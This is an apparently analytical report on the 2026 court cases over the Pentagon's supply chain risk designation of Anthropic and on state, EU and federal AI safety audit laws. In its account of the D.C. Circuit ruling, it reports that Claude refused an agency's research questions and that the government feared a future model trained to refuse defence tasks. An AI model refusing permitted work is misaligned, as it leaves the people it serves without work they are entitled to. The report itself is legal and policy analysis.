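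She vacated the designation and Hegseth's directive, and granted a permanent injunction because vacating them would not have stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She also denied the government's request to delay the injunction for seven days. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) calls the decision the clearest limit yet on government reprisals against technology vendors for speaking out about how their products should be used. But the injunction protects only Anthropic, and a district judge's opinion does not bind other courts, so another developer that the government punished for refusing an "any lawful use" term would have to bring its own case.

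Anthropic regained the right to compete for federal work and to sell to companies that also sold to the Pentagon, as far as this case could secure it. The ruling did not give Anthropic its contract back, and the department could still refuse the two bans and buy from companies that accepted all lawful uses. Harlow had told the court in July that the department was winding down its use of Claude and expected to finish by 30 September. According to Mongan, most civilian agencies were still working with Anthropic and two had paused their contracts.

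On 3 September, a week after the judgment, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its industrial suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He named no statute in the quoted statement. If he meant Section 3252, he was contradicting the court. But Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* points out that the separate designation under Section 4713 was still in force, because the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend it. Defence contractors therefore could not safely rely on the California judgment alone to put Claude back into a military system.

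The government filed the only known appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, challenging the preliminary injunction. It did not seek an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to suspend the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation in September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The April appeal probably no longer matters in practice, because a permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one.

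To challenge the August judgment, the government would have needed to file a new notice of appeal, normally within 60 days. That period ended on 26 October. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said an appeal was expected, but it is unclear from public reports whether the government filed one.

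## The supply chain exclusion upheld in Washington (April to November 2026)

Judge Lin's judgment left one of Hegseth's two exclusions in force because she had no power to review it. He had based that exclusion on Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion 2–1. The ruling matters to other developers because nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests.

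### Why there were two cases

Before Congress passed FASCSA in December 2018, it dealt with risky suppliers one at a time, banning the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and then the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from government systems. FASCSA gave agencies a standing procedure. Section 4713 lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier, whether a direct seller or a subcontractor, from the agency's purchases of information technology. This includes ordinary office computers, which Section 3252 does not cover.

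A supplier has 60 days from the notice of its exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to Lawfare. A separate provision, 41 U.S.C. § 1327, sends these petitions directly to that court, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March, the same day it sued in San Francisco. The D.C. Circuit was therefore not reviewing Lin's ruling, and neither court could overrule the other.

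### Two definitions of supply chain risk

The definitions in the two statutes share most of their words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
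| To what | A national security system | "Covered articles", which include most information technology |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function |

To subvert a system is to undermine it, and an adversary is an enemy. "Manipulate" is less clear, because it can mean simply controlling something or controlling it by deception. If the word has its neutral sense, Section 4713 covers a photocopier whose maker openly designed it not to copy banknotes, since the maker arranged the design to control what the machine does.

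To exclude a supplier whose product fits the definition, an agency head must also determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Section 3252 sets the same two conditions.

### Acting before giving notice

Unlike Section 3252, FASCSA normally gives a supplier a chance to respond. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend the exclusion. The agency must tell the supplier about the recommendation and, as far as security allows, explain the reasons. The supplier then has 30 days to reply, and the agency head must consider the reply before deciding.

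If an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, he may decide first and give notice afterwards. He must still complete the steps he skipped as soon as practicable and make any changes that the supplier's reply justifies.

Hegseth used the urgent procedure. He signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at the latest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, as Anthropic (2026) recorded in its opening brief.

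The 180 days for removing Claude ended on 2 September. If the department had given ordinary notice on 3 March, Anthropic's time to reply would have run out in early April, five months before that deadline, so it is hard to see why the matter was urgent. The government's best answer is that 180 days was an outer limit, and that a department that fears a product will want to start removing it at once, even if the work takes months.

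### The refused stay and the argument

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March for a stay, which would have suspended the exclusion while the case continued. The court refused on 8 April in an *Order* (2026) that did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because a company cannot recover this kind of lost revenue from the government even if it wins. But it considered "financial harm to a single private company" less serious than having judges manage how the department obtained AI during a military conflict.

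The same three judges heard the case on 19 May. Donald Trump had appointed Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, and George H. W. Bush had appointed Karen LeCraft Henderson. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every large language model, as the government conceded in California. The two judges also seemed to think that the department's lack of trust in Anthropic itself could justify treating its model as a risk.

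Henderson saw no evidence of malice and told Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, that the designation was "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Dunbar replied that even if the statute covered reckless behaviour, Hegseth had not accused the company of any.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could control deployed models and relied instead, as in California, on the risk of hidden limits in future ones. Anthropic argued in its reply brief, quoted in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, that this retreat alone made the designation unlawful. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The government had argued in its brief a week earlier that Hegseth's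 assessment rested on months of experience with the company and its model, and that judges owe the most deference to predictions about national security.

Anthropic had also asked the department to reconsider. Hegseth refused, and on 4 June the company told the court that it had received his decision. The court then combined the case with a second petition from Anthropic, which apparently challenged the refusal, and ordered more briefs. Henderson would not have ordered the extra briefs, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

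### Judge Katsas's opinion for the majority

Katsas wrote the opinion (192 F.4th 537), and Rao joined it. He read "manipulate" neutrally, to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas called it a "certainty", not only a risk, that the company would do so, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the statute made them irrelevant.

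The comparison with Section 3252 supports this reading. Congress could have reused that section's older definition, which includes the words "adversary" and "subvert", but it chose broader words for Section 4713. The word "maliciously" describes only one item on the list, the introduction of an unwanted function. Congress would not have needed to add that word if every item already required malice.

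The majority also held that courts should resolve ambiguity in this statute in the government's favour because the statute concerns national security, as Steptoe explains. This holding is more contestable because in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. The panel's rule rests on the statute's subject rather than the agency's expertise, but its effect is similar to the deference that *Loper Bright* rejected.

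Katsas relied on two main pieces of evidence in assessing whether Claude posed a real risk. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Anthropic had put press reports into the record that identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

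Katsas then wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. For example, if a missile defence system used Claude to match interceptors to targets, and Anthropic decided that this broke its ban on autonomous warfare, the company could not change the installed model, but it could train the next one to refuse.

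The evidence for this fear is fairly weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government took its examples of refusals from the commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic resolved the problem after someone raised it. Those refusals do show that a model can frustrate a government user. But a refusal that a developer trains openly is easier to detect than a hidden one. Before installing a new version of Claude, the department could ask it to match interceptors to targets and keep the old version if it refused. The majority did not require the department to prove that such tests would fail, because the court only had to decide whether the concern was reasonable.

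The majority also accepted that no milder measure would have been enough. It held that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude. Anthropic had objected that the designation, unlike an ordinary termination, branded it a security threat. The court doubted that this had harmed the company, because its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. It added that the department would have had to state the same security concerns if it had ended the contracts instead.

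The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had a legitimate need to act quickly, and that a prompt explanation and a later chance to contest the decision satisfied due process. It agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy but found no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion. The department had tolerated the advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. In the majority's view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

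### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought "otherwise manipulate" took its meaning from the words before it. A library rule against "stealing, defacing or otherwise handling" books would not forbid borrowing them, because "stealing" and "defacing" show what kind of handling the library means. Similarly, she argued, "otherwise manipulate" covers only deliberately subversive or deceptive manipulation, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Anthropic had told the department what its restrictions were and enforced them in good faith.

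The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reverses her position in its summary of the case, describing her as arguing that Anthropic fell within the definition. MeriTalk quotes her opinion, in which she wrote that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

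She also said that, under the majority's reading, a contractor whose terms the Secretary dislikes could "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The National Law Review gives two examples of how far the definition now extends. A company that sells software by subscription might "deny" the government access because it can cut off customers who do not pay. A developer might "manipulate" its own application by sending out routine updates. OpenAI, which the department chose as a supplier on the day it broke with Anthropic, runs filters on its models and keeps control of them, so on the majority's reading it also manipulates its product.

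Katsas could reply that an agency head must still find the risk serious enough to make exclusion necessary, and that no Secretary could find this of a photocopier designed not to copy banknotes. But the definition by itself now rules out little, so suppliers' protection depends mainly on those further findings, which the majority reviewed leniently.

### What separates the two courts

The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Lin had reasonably found none. Someone could agree with both courts on this point and conclude that Congress wrote two different laws.

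The statutes also explain why the courts looked for different evidence. Lin wanted a reason to expect covert sabotage, such as proof that the department's tests would miss a hidden restriction. The majority read Section 4713 to cover a restriction even if it was not hidden or malicious, so the lack of that proof mattered less.

Their other disagreements are about the facts or what the facts prove. Lin gave little weight to the dispute over the overseas operation, because Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object. The majority thought the dispute had left the department reasonably uncertain whether Claude would work when needed.

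Both statutes allow exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found no sign that Hegseth had considered any, while the majority accepted his preference for a complete break. Lin concluded that the department had time to hear from Anthropic first, because the plan was to phase out Claude over about six months, but the majority still found that the department needed to act quickly.

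The two courts disagree most sharply over speech, though both applied the First Amendment to largely the same events. Lin relied on what officials had written about Anthropic's "rhetoric" and its conduct in the press, while the majority relied on the years in which the department had not retaliated. Part of the difference may come from what each court was reviewing. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order to contractors to stop dealing with the company, which look more like punishment than an exclusion limited to the department's own systems and contracts.

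The differences in wording between the two statutes explain only part of the opposite results. The government would still have lost under Section 3252 on the D.C. Circuit majority's view of the facts, because that statute requires an adversary. But on Lin's view of the facts, the government had not analyzed milder measures, had given no notice and had retaliated, so Anthropic would have won under Section 4713 even with the majority's broad definition.

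Lin's view seems stronger on urgency, given the length of the phase-out. The evidence on speech is more evenly balanced. The officials' words suggest resentment of Anthropic's public statements, but the timing of Hegseth's first threat favours the government.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider, or the full court to hear the case en banc. The full court rehears a case only if a majority of its active judges vote to do so. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the petition raises four questions:

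- whether Section 4713 reaches suppliers with no hostile intent, since the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor";
- whether Hegseth unlawfully bypassed the notice and reply that the statute provides;
- whether the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own decisions on due process;
- whether the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

One objection in the petition is that the majority excused procedural shortfalls because an earlier chance to reply "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. His later refusal to reconsider gives that conclusion some support, because he had Anthropic's objections by then. But an official already defending a decision in court has reasons to stand by it that he would not have had in early March. If a later refusal is enough to prove that earlier notice would have made no difference, an agency can skip the notice at little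 risk.

Anthropic can support its due process argument with the D.C. Circuit's August ruling for Hesai, a Chinese sensor company that the Pentagon had listed without notice. The majority in Anthropic's case relied on urgency, which is one way to distinguish the two cases. A judge who doubts the urgency would find it harder to explain why Hesai was entitled to prior notice and Anthropic was not.

Anthropic had far more outside support than the government. Outsiders filed 15 briefs, according to the petition. Those who filed for Anthropic before the decision included 149 former judges, former service secretaries, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the threat to use the Defense Production Act. On 20 October, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case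 (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The number of briefs may help persuade judges that the case matters to people besides the two parties, though it is little evidence of who is right.

The government's main outside supporter before the decision was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), his criticism of Lin's judgment, Thayer agreed that judges must be able to review national security claims, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is the best case for the exclusion, because a commander has the same problem whether the supplier's motive is sabotage or conscience. It is a weaker case for putting saboteurs and conscientious suppliers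 in the same legal category, since a commander can learn of an openly stated restriction before relying on the product.

In November, Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a brief against rehearing cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. The government filed its answer on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Federal appeal rules allow an answer to a rehearing petition only if the court requests one, so at least some interest from the court seems likely, though courts also request answers to petitions that they then deny.

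The claim that little is at stake is hard to reconcile with the majority's definition. A week after the ruling, the CCIA (2026) took the opposite view in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*. The CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court and was not neutral, but its complaint that contractors now face more uncertainty follows from the wording of the decision.

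By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts reject most petitions for rehearing. If the court rejects this one, Anthropic can still seek Supreme Court review.

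### What contractors may do in the meantime

A petition for rehearing normally delays the mandate, the formal order that ends a case in an appeals court. The delay does not help Anthropic's customers, because the exclusion does not depend on the panel's decision taking effect. It has applied since March, and the court refused in April to suspend it. Even if the full court agrees to rehear the case, the exclusion will remain in force until a court suspends it or sets it aside, or the department withdraws it.

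Contractors may therefore not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but may use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk explained after the April order. For example, an engineering company that designs bridges for the army, a state highway department and private developers cannot use Claude to check the army's drawings, but can use it for the other two clients. The exclusion also does not stop the company from using Claude on a contract with a civilian federal agency.

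The exclusion can apply to a contractor through a standard clause already in its contract, a change to the contract that names Anthropic, or a direct instruction from the department. The standard clause relies on SAM, the government's online register of contractors, which contractors must search for new exclusion orders at least every three months. By mid-October the department had not posted an order against Anthropic there, according to Steptoe, which considers posting necessary to apply the exclusion broadly. A company whose contract contains only the standard clause could therefore argue that nothing yet forbids it to use Claude, but acting on that argument would put its relationship with its largest customer at considerable risk.

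The department has also suggested that contractors cannot use excluded products on certain systems even for work outside any federal contract. Steptoe thinks this may exceed the department's power under FASCSA. If the engineering company keeps all its projects on one network, it might have to choose between separating the army's work from the rest and giving up Claude altogether. The National Law Review predicts that some companies will give up Claude.

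Contractors have also received requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products, and the wording varies. A certificate that covers only work on a particular contract is fairly easy to sign truthfully, but one that covers the whole company is harder because Claude may be running inside software bought from another vendor. A company that signs without checking risks making a false statement to the government, and that could cost more than replacing the software.

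## Laws and agreements that go beyond notice (July to November 2026)

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic gave other developers a reason to drop restrictions. In the same months, other public bodies pressed developers to keep their safeguards, or at least to let outsiders check them. Illinois passed a law requiring audits, the European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models, and six American companies promised the White House they would work with outside auditors. Of these measures, only the European rules let a regulator object that a developer's policy is too weak.

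### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier models and the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House.

Most of the act follows California's SB 53, including the size thresholds and the 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework with a justification. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but does not require large developers to have a framework or an audit until 2028.

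The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor therefore checks whether the company has met that section's duties to write, publish and follow a framework, publish changes to it, and issue a transparency report with each new model. The audit report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the company has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority.

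The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. For example, a developer might reserve its strongest safeguards for a model that could plan an entire biological attack without human help. An auditor might think this threshold far too high but would have no ground under the act to report it as a violation. The auditor could object only if the framework failed to describe one of the ten required matters, such as how the developer sets its thresholds. A developer can therefore still weaken its policy in Illinois, as in California, if it publishes the new text and a reason.

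The audit does make secret changes harder. If a company raised its threshold in March without updating the text on its website, outsiders would not notice, but an auditor who arrived in October could find test results that should have triggered safeguards under the published text and did not. The act gives auditors access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the Attorney General, who can sue a developer that breaks its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

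The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or require it to read them on the developer's premises. Because the act, like SB 53, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of "catastrophic risk", an auditor would normally have little reason to examine a contract with the Pentagon.

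Anthropic has asked for a stronger check than this. In June, Dario Amodei proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models and that the release of any model that failed be "blocked or reversed", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The company also suggested that an independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's risk report, saying whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of the risk. A developer could still rewrite its framework, but the evaluator might then say publicly that its model had become too dangerous.

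### California's voluntary audits

California had no AI audit requirement when the Assembly committee considered SB 813 in July. It still has none, although Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September.

SB 813 creates an official designation for expert assessors, called independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how an organization qualifies and when it can lose the designation. These organizations need expertise in assessing a model's risks, so they could examine more than compliance. But under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

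The act offers developers one modest incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could present the audit in court but still lose.

The companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A version of the bill published by CalMatters gives the agency until 1 January 2029 to set up the registry. Neither law affects a developer's freedom to change its framework. They might make a later audit requirement more practical, because it is hard for a legislature to require annual audits if few people are qualified to do them.

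### The European Commission's powers

The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The AI Office would usually begin with a request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Article 92 also lets the office investigate systemic risks, and the office can ask for access to the model through its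 API or to its source code.

Article 93 then allows the Commission to require changes. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards against that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model.

The Act caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Even a tenth of the €600 million maximum would be far more than the $1 million that California can seek for a violation of SB 53.

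A developer can weaken its framework in the EU without asking permission, but publishing an honest reason is not enough, as it is in California. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever their own documents promise. If a developer announced that it was dropping its filter against questions about nerve agents because competitors had none, the AI Office could test the model without the filter. If the results were alarming, the Commission could tell the company to restore the filter or restrict the model in the EU, though the company could keep selling the unfiltered model elsewhere.

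Signing the Code of Practice makes a provider's position more predictable, since a signatory can show compliance by following the code. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which may help a signatory that has generally kept them. But a signatory accepts specific duties that officials can easily check, such as sending the AI Office each changed framework within five business days. A company outside the code has no such deadline, but it must still answer a request for the same document. Signing doesn't protect a company from an evaluation or a fine.

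In late August the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Some concerned security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of these requests, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The letters were headed "Simple request for information", but Mätzler warns providers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were not as simple as the heading suggested. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

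It is uncertain how far the Commission will go against American companies. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Donald Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. A developer has less reason to keep an expensive safeguard if it expects only questions from the Commission than if it expects a fine of several hundred million euros.

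### The White House accord and the FTC

Trump's administration preferred promises to regulation. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

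- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems are fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

On paper this goes further than SB 53, which requires no audit. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no testing method. Each company therefore decides what its controls are for and what the auditor measures. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Until those standards exist, a company could loosen a control and still receive a favourable audit, because the looser control would work as intended.

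The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". A court could not punish a signatory under the accord for dismissing its auditor, and the accord contains no reported duty to tell the public. Several executives attended the meeting without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The text leaves open whether its measures will later become law.

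A company's own statements about the accord could still have legal consequences. If a developer advertised that outsiders audited its controls after it had stopped the audits, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the claim as deceptive, and California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk might apply too. The FTC has an open inquiry into AI laboratories, which can uncover misleading claims but does not itself change what a company must do. The FTC's power over deception also does not normally prevent a company from openly leaving the accord.

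### The executive branch against state laws

Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law when the two conflict or when Congress clearly reserves a subject for itself. A President cannot pre-empt a state law just by issuing an order, so Trump's administration has tried several indirect methods.

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for any state whose AI rules counted as "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*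 (2026). The proposal would have let states keep general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children. SB 53 would be hard to fit within those exceptions because it regulates how developers manage the risks of their models.

On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as pre-empted because they conflict with federal regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to do this. EPIC has the better argument on SB 53. No federal statute specifies what developers must publish when they change a safety framework, so California's rule has little to conflict with.

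Lawsuits can put pressure on a state even without a judgment. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which mainly addressed discrimination by automated decisions. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have been the only reason for the change, but the cost of a federal case gives a legislature one more reason to compromise.

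A challenge to SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would probably rely on free speech as well as pre-emption. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that having to justify a change to its framework similarly forces it to express an opinion on a controversial subject. California could answer that a framework describes how a company manages physical dangers from its product, and that the developer only has to give its real reason for the change. The state's position seems stronger here than it was on hate speech, but the requirement to publish a justification is easier to challenge than the requirement to publish the new text. If a court struck down only the justification requirement, the public would still see the change within 30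 days.

### Bills in Congress

Congress can override the state laws directly, and its members have tried several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to use the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed a narrower draft, which would displace only the state rules that conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

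The most developed proposal, a 4 June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, federal law would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and let licensed auditors check every six months whether they followed it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would have made a long breach much more expensive than under SB 53. But the audits would have checked only whether a developer followed its own framework, so it could still have chosen a weaker one. The federal duties would also have expired after three years, along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them.

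Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It includes risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in those areas.

The section covers rules on risk transparency, which include the duty to publish and justify a changed framework. Whether California's version would survive depends largely on the word "new". If it means obligations that states adopt after the federal act, SB 53 would survive, because it has been in force since January 2026. If it means any obligation beyond the federal ones, California's rule could be overridden. Illinois's audits are harder to classify, because the state has already enacted them but they do not begin until 2028.

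The loss would matter most if the federal replacement were weaker. If Congress required developers to publish a framework once a year but not to report changes in between, a developer that published in January and raised a threshold in February could keep the change from the American public for eleven months. If the developer had signed the EU code, the AI Office would still learn of the change within days.

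In a 19 November explanation of the bill, Trahan now calls instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people better than the federal act would remain in force. If the final act required audits every six months, that requirement would probably replace Illinois's annual audit. California's 30-day rule would remain if the federal act allowed 60 days or required no notice of changes. Somebody would have to decide which law is more protective, and some comparisons would be harder. For example, a federal rule might give developers only ten days to report a change but let them report it confidentially to an agency.

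The elections in November made Trahan's approach more likely to prevail. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade association CCIA, warned that differing state rules burden smaller companies most. This is a weak objection to the notification requirement, which applies only above $500 million in revenue and is nearly identical in California, New York and Illinois. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to preempting state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He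 was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, although his own Utah bill would require developers to publish their safety protocols. As of early December, Congress had passed none of the preemption proposals, and the state notification requirements still stood.

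## Proposals for predictable limits on military use (February to December 2026)

The laws on frameworks, notices and audits don't settle which military uses a developer may refuse, and none of them protects a developer that an agency excludes for refusing. Since February, scholars and legislators have looked for rules that agencies and developers could both rely on before a dispute starts. Some of these rules would go into contracts. Others would require Congress to act. It could limit how the military uses AI, so that developers no longer have to, or limit what an agency may do to a developer that refuses.

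### Terms a contract could contain

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) doubts that military AI should be regulated by contract, because such agreements bind only the parties who sign them and nobody debates them in public first. But she also argues, in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (2026), that a contractor can restrict the government's use of its product. How far depends on the acquisition route, the type of contract and the negotiated terms, so better drafting could make some difference. It could also matter outside the armed forces, because the Pentagon buys more technology than any other federal body and, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes, its contract requirements can become de facto rules elsewhere.

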